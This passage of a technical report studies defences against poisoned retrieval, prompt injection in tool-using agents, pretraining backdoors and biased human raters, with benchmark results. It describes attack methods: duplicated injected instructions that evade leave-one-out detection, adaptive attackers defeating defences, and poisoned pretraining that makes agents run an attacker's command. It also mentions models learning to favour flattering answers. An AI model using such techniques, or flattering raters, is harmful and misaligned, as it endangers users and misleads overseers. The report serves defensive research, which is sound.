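The third step works like a median, so more than half of the groups must be clean. With one bad text, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. With two, only 20 are clean, so the guarantee no longer applies. The agent would need to retrieve eleven texts to tolerate two bad ones. The tests used a poisoning rate of 20%, or 1.6 texts out of eight, which is near the limit of what the guarantee covers.

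The guarantee is also weaker than a vote certificate, because it limits how far the combined embedding can move but doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. For Mistral 7B under attack, the average limit was 1.2 to 1.6 radians. A right angle is 1.57 radians, so the combined embedding could in theory point in an almost unrelated direction.

Tan and colleagues compared the two systems on the same questions. In this table, an attack succeeds if the poisoned text makes the model answer incorrectly.

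| Model and defence | Natural Questions: right without attack | Right under attack | Attacks that succeed | HotpotQA: right without attack | Right under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, none | 61% | 26% | 46% | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B, RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B, PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% | 49% | 37% | 3% |
| Vicuna 7B, none | 67% | 31% | 45% | 55% | 23% | 43% |
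| Vicuna 7B, RobustRAG | 48% | 40% | 8% | 44% | 31% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B, PRA-RAG | 53% | 49% | 1% | 50% | 49% | 0% |

PRA-RAG stops more attacks but doesn't always answer more questions correctly. With Mistral on HotpotQA, only 3% of attacks on PRA-RAG succeeded, but it answered 37% of questions correctly, compared with 56% for RobustRAG. PRA-RAG's main advantage is speed. It took about 6 seconds per question, while RobustRAG took about 26 because it runs the model once for each group. Both models in the table are small and old. With GPT-5 mini, between 0% and 9% of attacks on PRA-RAG succeeded.

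### What isolation loses

Some questions need facts from more than one document. Suppose one document reports a back door in version 2.3 of a library, and another records that a company's server runs version 2.3. A model that reads each document separately cannot tell that the server is at risk. Grouping documents helps only if these two land in the same group, which has a one in nine chance of happening if an agent divides ten documents into pairs at random. RobustRAG's keyword step can combine facts from different documents, but it drops any fact that appears in too few answers.

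The table shows no clear sign of this weakness on HotpotQA, where it should appear because the questions were designed to require several documents. RobustRAG lowered Vicuna's score by 11 points on HotpotQA but by 19 on Natural Questions, and it didn't lower Mistral's score on either. Perhaps one passage was often enough, or the models could answer some questions without any.

Voting also fails when one source is right and the rest are wrong. If the developers of library A announce a back door today, nine older reviews that recommend the library will outvote them. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and aim for a robust answer only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. An agent could give a verified announcement ten votes, but an attacker who took over that source would then control all ten.

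Retrieving many documents can also make a result look safer than it is. RobustRAG ignores answers of "I don't know", so if only three of ten documents address the question and all three agree, altering two of those three is enough to change the result.

### Removing one passage at a time

Leave-one-out influence keeps all the documents together and measures what each one contributes. For a passage X and an action or answer Y,

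influence of X = log P(Y | full prompt) − log P(Y | prompt without X)

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the agent instead proposes to email a password file to a stranger. The model gives this action a probability of 90% with the full prompt, 85% with the user's request removed and 2% with the web page removed. The request has an influence of 0.06 nats and the page 3.8 nats, so the proposal is due almost entirely to the page.

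In a normal task, by contrast, the user's request has more influence than the page. If the user asks the agent to email a summary of the page to a colleague, removing the request might lower the probability of sending the email from 90% to 1%, while removing the page might lower it to 60%. The request then has an influence of 4.5 nats and the page 0.4.

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Before the agent takes a risky step such as sending a message, the system measures the influence of the user's request and of each tool result on the proposed action, divided by the action's length. It treats any result with more influence than the request as suspect. Another model then removes any instructions from the suspect text, and the agent chooses again.

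CausalArmor also hides the agent's reasoning that followed the suspect text, because the agent may already have accepted the injected instruction there. Without this step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. CausalArmor uses a separate model with 12 billion parameters to make its measurements, because commercial services often do not provide the required probabilities.

### Results for agents that use tools

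Three other defences from 2026 also look for the text that caused an action. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites all outside text at once to make it less commanding. For example, a direct order to send a report becomes a neutral remark that the text recommends sending it. AttriGuard then runs the agent again and blocks any tool call that the agent no longer makes.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the agent after each tool result with different combinations of original and cleaned text. It also follows the results over several steps, because an injected instruction may take effect long after the agent reads it. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) avoids reruns. It finds the text that led to an action by using a model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each word. A second model then checks that text against written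 rules.

All four groups used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel and office tasks while reading text that may contain injected instructions. The table gives average attack success rates for two of the defences.

| Defence and agent model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | Tasks completed without attack, with defence | Time taken |
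|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% | 0.1% | 93% | 87% | 1.2 times |
| CausalArmor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.2% | 0.2% | 89% | 82% | 1.3 times |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 0.5% | 54% | 56% | 1.3 times |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 0% | 58% | 67% | 2.8 times |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15% | 0% | 60% | 54% | 2.9 times |

The times are not strictly comparable because He and colleagues measured theirs during attacks. AttriGuard's apparent gain in usefulness on Gemini 2.5 Flash is nine tasks out of 92. AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 22% to at most 1%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 73% to 71%. Zhang and colleagues observed no successful attacks on AgentSentry, which completed 76% of tasks under attack and had a false alarm rate of 2% to 5% in normal use.

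Whether such a defence is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. With Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor prevents about 6.5 successful attacks per hundred attempts but makes the agent fail about six more normal tasks per hundred. If one task in a thousand contains an attack, the defence does more good than harm only if a successful attack is roughly a thousand times as harmful as a failed task. That is quite possible for an agent that can transfer money or leak passwords.

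The case is much stronger against an attacker that adapts. In the DoomArena benchmark, an attacking model reads the conversation and rewrites a shop's product data in response. The attack succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time without a defence and 3.7% of the time with CausalArmor. The defence reduced normal task completion from 74% to 71%. By the same calculation, a successful attack would have to do only about 30 times as much harm as a failed task.

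He and colleagues let an attacker who knew the defence make up to 200 attempts on each of 61 tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to delete injected instructions, had stopped every fixed attack on these tasks but failed on 30% of the tasks against this attacker. The failure rate of MELON, which checks what the agent would do without the user's request, rose from 0% to 82%. AttriGuard failed on 6.6% of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3. With 500 attempts on Gemini, MELON's failure rate rose to 90%, while AttriGuard's stayed the same.

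### Copies that hide each other

Suppose the attacker puts the instruction to email the password file on two web pages. The probability that the agent emails the file is 90% if it reads both pages, 89% if it reads only one and 2% if it reads neither. Removing one page changes the log-probability by 0.01 nats, less than the 0.06 nats from removing the user's request, so neither page looks suspicious. Removing both pages changes it by 3.8 nats.

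Duplicates therefore distort a vote by adding to the false answer's total, but they defeat a leave-one-out test by making each other look harmless.

Splitting an instruction into parts doesn't have the same effect, because if the agent acts only after reading every part, removing any one of them stops the action, and each gets a high score. Kim and colleagues argue that attacks spread over several messages usually still depend on one decisive passage, and CausalArmor handled such attacks well on AgentDojo. But an attacker can remove that dependence by repeating the decisive passage.

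An agent can test pairs of passages as well as single ones. Twenty passages form 190 pairs, but an attacker who plants three copies forces the agent to test 1,140 groups of three. Kim and colleagues suggest approximate Shapley values, which average a passage's contribution over the orders in which the agent could add the passages. In the example, each copy's value would be about 1.9 nats, enough to stand out. But with k copies, each value is about 3.8/k nats, so many copies can still escape detection.

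AttriGuard largely avoids the problem because it weakens all outside text together, including every copy. But its test shows only that outside text caused the action, not which passage did. An agent could run this kind of test first and search for the responsible passages only when the test flags an action.

### Why high influence does not prove bad intent

A user who asks an agent to pay an electricity bill wants the bill to determine the amount. A single official notice should also be able to change what an agent believes about a library. In both cases, one document has a large influence because it contains the information the agent needs.

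CausalArmor tries to allow for this by comparing each passage with the user's request. AgentWatcher uses rules, including one that instructions needed for the user's task do not count as injection. If the user asks the agent to act on an email from Alice, a rule can allow the instructions in that email. But the agent would still need to establish that Alice wrote it, because an attacker may have written it in her name.

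No test of influence can help when the user has told the agent to follow a document's instructions. He and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit, so the attacker only has to add an item. They excluded 62 of 944 attack cases from their evaluation, either for this reason or because the attack only changed what the agent writes.

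These defences also protect mainly against instructions, not false claims. If someone forges an audit to show that a library is safe, a model that removes commands will leave that claim in place, and the agent will still have to decide how much to believe it.

### Separating instructions from data

Capping a document's influence is the wrong way to handle instructions. A document of doubtful honesty can still be weak evidence, so it makes sense to give it a small weight, but an instruction from someone with no authority over the agent should have none. If an agent obeys such instructions 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

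Developers can instead design the agent to separate instructions from data. In CaMeL, a system from 2025, the model plans its steps from the user's request before it reads any outside text. That text can supply details such as an address or an amount, but it cannot add steps to the plan.

CaMeL stopped every attack in He and colleagues' tests on fixed attacks, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it completed only 38% of normal tasks, compared with 58% for the unprotected agent, and took about 14 times as long. An agent that has to plan before it reads cannot easily change its plan when it learns something new. IPIGuard also plans ahead, but it is less strict and lets the agent look up more information along the way. It completed 74% of tasks, and 3.4% of attacks succeeded against it.

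An agent that uses separation still needs weighting, because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. If the plan is to pay an invoice, a forged invoice can supply the wrong account number. Wang and colleagues describe a similar attack that leaves an email's recipient unchanged but adds a phishing advertisement to its text. An agent needs separation to avoid following instructions in documents, and weighting, checks or votes to decide which of the documents' claims to believe.

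### How resistant are recent models?

Developers also train models to ignore injected instructions. In its June 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for injection through outside content. It has since released Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents as an upgrade in coding, reasoning and vision.

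According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the June system card, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, so it matters what the percentage counts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, the newer model is very hard to attack. If it is the success rate of a single attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed 56% of the time against the newer model and 99% against Opus 4.8.

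## Can training limit the influence of each example?

A language model also forms beliefs during training, before it reads any documents for a user. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the loss, which is its average prediction error over a huge collection of text. Examples planted in that text can give the model false beliefs at this stage.

A developer could measure one example's influence by retraining the model without it. That takes a full training run per example, so researchers usually estimate the influence instead.

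### The influence function of a trained model

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought Hampel's influence function to modern machine learning. If an example z gets slightly more weight in training, the parameters move at the rate

−H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) is the rate at which the loss on z changes with each parameter. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. For a one-parameter model, the formula reduces to ψ(x − T)/E[ψ′], the influence function of an M-estimator.

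Removing one of n examples is the same as changing its weight by −1/n, so the loss on a test example t changes by about

(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Suppose z has a gradient of 1 for each of two parameters, and the average loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. Per unit of weight, z moves the first parameter by 0.1 and the second by 10. An attacker can therefore change the model most where few other examples constrain it. The formula also puts no limit on the gradient, so ordinary training does not limit how much one example can change the model.

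Koh and Liang checked the estimate on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For the 500 most influential training images, the predicted changes closely matched the actual changes after retraining.

Large neural networks violate the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point, and that training reaches that point. Networks have many good solutions and flat directions that leave H without an inverse, and developers often stop training early. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the curvature, which also penalises movement away from the current parameters.

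Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that influence function estimates often fail to predict the result of retraining without an example. They do predict how the trained model would change if it were adjusted to drop an example while keeping its other predictions about the same. This is enough to find mislabelled data, but it is less useful for investigating an attack, because the estimate describes a small adjustment to the poisoned model, not the model that clean data would have produced.

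Two training runs on the same data give different models, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies how an example changes the whole distribution of possible models. It derives the influence formula as a limiting case, without assuming that the training loss has a single lowest point. In a small regression task, removing one example changed the average prediction most, while removing a different example changed the distribution most, mainly by making the results of training less predictable. A test that measures only average predictions would miss a planted example of this kind.

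### Estimates for large models

Inverting H takes on the order of d³ operations for a model with d parameters, or 10²⁷ for a model with a billion. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues avoided this computation by using EK-FAC, which approximates H layer by layer from much smaller matrices. They applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

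*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not use H. It repeatedly makes random changes to the trained parameters, within a region where the model still works well, and records the losses on the training example and the test example each time. The influence is minus the covariance of these losses. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight would lower the loss on the test example. The method applies the idea of the posterior influence function to a neural network.

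This method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries on the largest language models tested. It predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC for image classifiers but less well for a small language model, probably because the random disturbances explored that model's parameters poorly.

Fast influence estimates are of little use if they identify the wrong text. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models, one with and one without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, then checked whether influence estimates traced the right answers to those sentences.

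The results varied widely by subject. Up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences for one grammatical pattern contained that pattern. For another pattern the figure was at most 30%, although a plain keyword search found it perfectly. For facts the figure was at most 35%. A model's answer about the capital of France might come from sentences that mention only Paris. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences named just one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% named both. Influence estimates can therefore narrow a search for poisoned text, but they are too unreliable to prove that a particular document caused a belief.

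Two features of current practice make influence scores even weaker against an attacker. First, Sindlinger and colleagues divide each score by the size of the gradients, as does *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), so that a few sentences with very large gradients don't dominate the ranking. This helps to find relevant text, but it discards gradient size, which Huber's method would cap. Second, when many poisoned documents teach the same thing, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. A leave-one-out test can miss an instruction that appears twice in a prompt for the same reason.

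*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) measured the influence of single examples directly by training 32 small language models and changing one row of text in one early training step. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a new passage predicted it about 0.04 nats better than those that had not. By the end of training, more than 9,000 steps later, the difference was too small to detect.

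### A few hundred documents

The influence of a single ordinary example may fade, but a few hundred coordinated ones can have a lasting effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports on 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The behaviour in this case was writing gibberish, which is harmless.

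At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. The attack worked equally well even though the 250 documents' share of the training tokens fell more than twentyfold, from 0.0035% for a 600-million-parameter model to 0.00016% for the largest. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, that is, trained it further on a smaller dataset, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

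Later work supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not the figure of 250 in particular. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times to plant a backdoor in its tool use. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. *Gaperon* (2025) planted harmless triggers that switch the language of the output, and they worked more than 98% of the time in models with 8 and 24 billion parameters. This extends the range of model sizes tested, but each trigger had 25,600 examples, so the result doesn't show whether a few hundred would be enough.

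Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, took agents through the whole process, with poison only in the first stage. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a trigger made of ordinary text, the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded was

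- 13% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters
- 52% for one with 1.7 billion
- 93% for one with 4 billion.

A rare string of characters worked much less well as a trigger, at 10.5% for the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. All the models read the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. It does show that later training on clean data doesn't reliably remove the effects of poisoning, at least in models up to this size.

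*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers part of an explanation. It solves a very simple model exactly to find how conspicuous, or strong, a trigger must be. If the model's internal features are fixed, reducing the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 requires a trigger 100 times as strong. If the model can learn a feature that detects the trigger, 10 times as strong is enough. Learning new features makes poisoning easier, but the required strength still rises as the poisoned share falls, so the theory does not explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant.

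### Overall and local contamination

Guarantees based on the contamination fraction do not rule out a backdoor, because they concern an average over all the data, and a backdoor matters only for inputs that contain the trigger. This is true even when the fraction is very small, where such guarantees should be strongest. The attack used less than one part in 28,000, while the median tolerates almost 50% bad data.

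Let ε be the overall share of poisoned documents, all of which contain the trigger, and let p be the share of honest documents that contain it. Among the documents with the trigger, the poisoned share is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)p)

If a collection of 100 million documents includes 250 poisoned ones, the local contamination depends on how many honest documents also contain the trigger. It is 100% if none do, 98% if five do, and about 2.4% if 10,000 do. If honest authors never use the trigger, adding more honest documents drives the overall contamination towards zero but leaves the local contamination at 100%. The attacker then controls far more than half of the data on how to respond to the trigger, and no method can recover the right answer from those data alone.

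Souly and colleagues do not prove this interpretation of their results. It explains why extra clean text gives so little protection, but not why 250 documents succeed where 100 fail, since the local contamination is 100% in both cases. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on the poison to learn the behaviour. Researchers could test the interpretation by choosing a trigger phrase that honest authors use at a steady rate. If the interpretation is right, the attacker should need more documents as the collection grows.

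Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study how poisoning damages a model's predictions on clean text. They prove that the parameters move by −εH⁻¹g, where g is the average gradient on the poison minus that on clean data. This is the influence function again. If the loss depends smoothly on ε, the loss on clean text rises only in proportion to ε². At a contamination of 0.00016%, ε² is about 3 × 10⁻¹². In their training runs, the damage instead grew with a non-integer power of ε. They suggest this happens because training stops before the parameters have settled in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Even so, an evaluation on ordinary text is unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

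### Clipping and noise

Developers can cap each example's influence during training. At every step, training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the parameters accordingly. Developers can shorten any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C while keeping its direction, which is Huber's clipping in many dimensions. In a batch of 256 examples, each clipped gradient then contributes at most C/256 to the average.

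Clipping limits each example's influence on one step but not on the whole run, because every later step starts from slightly different parameters. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, changing one row of text moved the final parameters by 44% of the distance between two runs with different random seeds, though the models behaved almost identically.

Differential privacy closes this gap by adding random noise to every clipped average. Computer scientists designed it to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data, but the same guarantee also limits poisoning. Under its strictest form, adding or removing one example changes the log-probability of any training outcome by at most c nats. (c is usually written ε, but this report uses ε for contamination.) With k bad examples, the limit is kc nats, as it is for an agent that caps each input.

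One such outcome is that the model has this backdoor. Suppose the probability of this is one in a million when the model is trained on clean data. The table gives the highest possible probability after an attack.

| Limit per example | 1 bad example | 10 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 1.01 in a million | 1.1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 12 in a million |
| 0.1 nats | 1.1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 2.2% | no limit |
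| 1 nat | 2.7 in a million | 2.2% | no limit | no limit |

The guarantee doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, and it applies to inputs with or without the trigger. But it weakens exponentially as the attacker adds examples. Practical versions also allow a small probability that the limit fails, and that probability grows with the number of added examples. The guarantee also depends on whether one example means a document or a training sequence. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so they would fill about 410 training sequences of 1,024 tokens.

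The noise is a bigger problem for large models. It is added to every parameter, so its length grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while each clipped gradient still has length at most C. Typically, the noise added to the sum of the gradients has a standard deviation of C for each parameter. For a model with a billion parameters and a batch of 256 examples, the average gradient then has length at most C, while the noise in it has length about 124C. Bringing the noise down to C would take a batch of about 32,000 examples. Part of the noise cancels out over many steps, but the developer still has to use far larger batches or accept a less accurate model.

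Clipping also discards information from unusual honest examples. Halder and colleagues analyse this trade-off for heavy-tailed data, where a higher cap preserves more of the rare honest values but admits more of the poison. If the probability that an honest value exceeds u falls as 1/u⁴, reducing contamination from 1% to 0.01% raises the cap that balances these two effects by a factor of about 3.2. The developer has to guess the contamination rate ε to set the cap, as in Huber's theory.

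Adjusting the cap can't fix a more basic problem, which is that the limit applies regardless of what an example contains. If it prevents a model from learning a backdoor from 250 documents, it also prevents the model from learning an obscure fact from 250 honest ones.

### Separate models and a vote

A developer can also divide the training documents into groups, train a separate model on each group, and let the models vote on every answer. Each document then affects only one model, so, as when each retrieved document gets one vote, k bad documents cannot change an answer that leads by more than 2k votes. This guarantee holds for each input separately, including inputs that contain the trigger.

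To guarantee an answer against 250 documents, the developer needs at least 501 models that all agree. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 models leaves each with about 520 million. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, each model could have 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments suggest how much accuracy is lost when training data is divided into even a few parts. Their model trained on 5.6 billion tokens chose the correct sentence in 86% of test pairs about words such as "anymore", and in 59% of pairs about the order of words in questions. A smaller model trained on 1.3 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of the data, scored 73% and 39%. Voting might recover some of the loss on the first test but hardly any on the second, where the smaller model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Even when four models all agree,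 their answer is guaranteed against only one bad document.

In practice, division may protect much better than guaranteed, because a backdoor seems to need a minimum number of documents. If a developer assigns 250 poisoned documents at random to ten models, each gets about 25, well below the 100 that failed at every model size in the 2025 study. The attacker would have to plant about 2,500 documents to give each model 250, and the number needed rises in proportion to the number of models. This reasoning is not a proof, because it assumes that the attacker cannot influence the assignment and that no other backdoor needs far fewer documents.

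### Human ratings as evidence

After the first stage of training, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to give answers that people prefer. Each comparison is evidence about what people want, but raters can be careless, biased or hostile.

In the standard model of such comparisons, a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is how much better A really is. The pull of one comparison on the estimate of d is never greater than 1, so ordinary preference learning already treats surprising ratings much as Huber's loss treats surprising readings. A developer can go further and assume that raters pick the wrong answer by accident with probability ε. The probability of preferring A is then

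ε + (1 − 2ε)/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

With ε at 5%, this probability always lies between 5% and 95%, so no comparison can have a likelihood ratio above 19. Suppose the system is confident that A is better, with d = 10, and a rater chooses B. In the standard model, that rating has a pull of nearly 1, the maximum. With the allowance for errors, its pull is about 0.0008, so the system practically ignores it, like a redescending estimator. Ignoring the rating is reasonable if the rater slipped, but it is a mistake if the rater belongs to a minority that really prefers B, because the rating then reflects a difference in taste rather than contamination.

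Allowing for random errors fails when many raters share a bias. In March 2026, Ghasemi and Crowley argued in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* that trust in a rater should depend on the subject. A rater may judge mathematics honestly but reward political answers that agree with their own opinions.

Suppose ten raters are all honest on 90% of questions, but seven of them favour flattering answers on the other 10%. Only 7% of all ratings are biased, and each rater is honest often enough to pass a test of overall reliability. On the questions where the raters differ, however, 70% of the ratings are biased, so the median rating favours flattery. As with a backdoor, contamination is low overall but high on certain inputs, though here nobody needs to have planned it. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that a system which successfully learns to please the mean or median rater will keep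 making mistakes on such questions, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

Their remedy learns a boundary for each rater between the contexts where that rater is reliable and those where they are not, and weights each rating accordingly. It learns these boundaries by occasionally checking ratings against a known right answer. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that the total loss then grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of decisions, even if no rater is reliable everywhere. They also show that wrongly distrusting an honest rater slows learning, while wrongly trusting a biased one leaves an error that more data do not remove.

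The proof depends on checking decisions against independent right answers. A developer can verify a sum, but often has no such answer on politics or taste, where bias is most likely. The checks must also cover the contexts that matter. If the system checks 1% of its decisions and a contested subject makes up 10% of them, it must make about 100,000 decisions to get 100 checks on that subject. For a context that arises once in a million decisions, it would need about ten billion.
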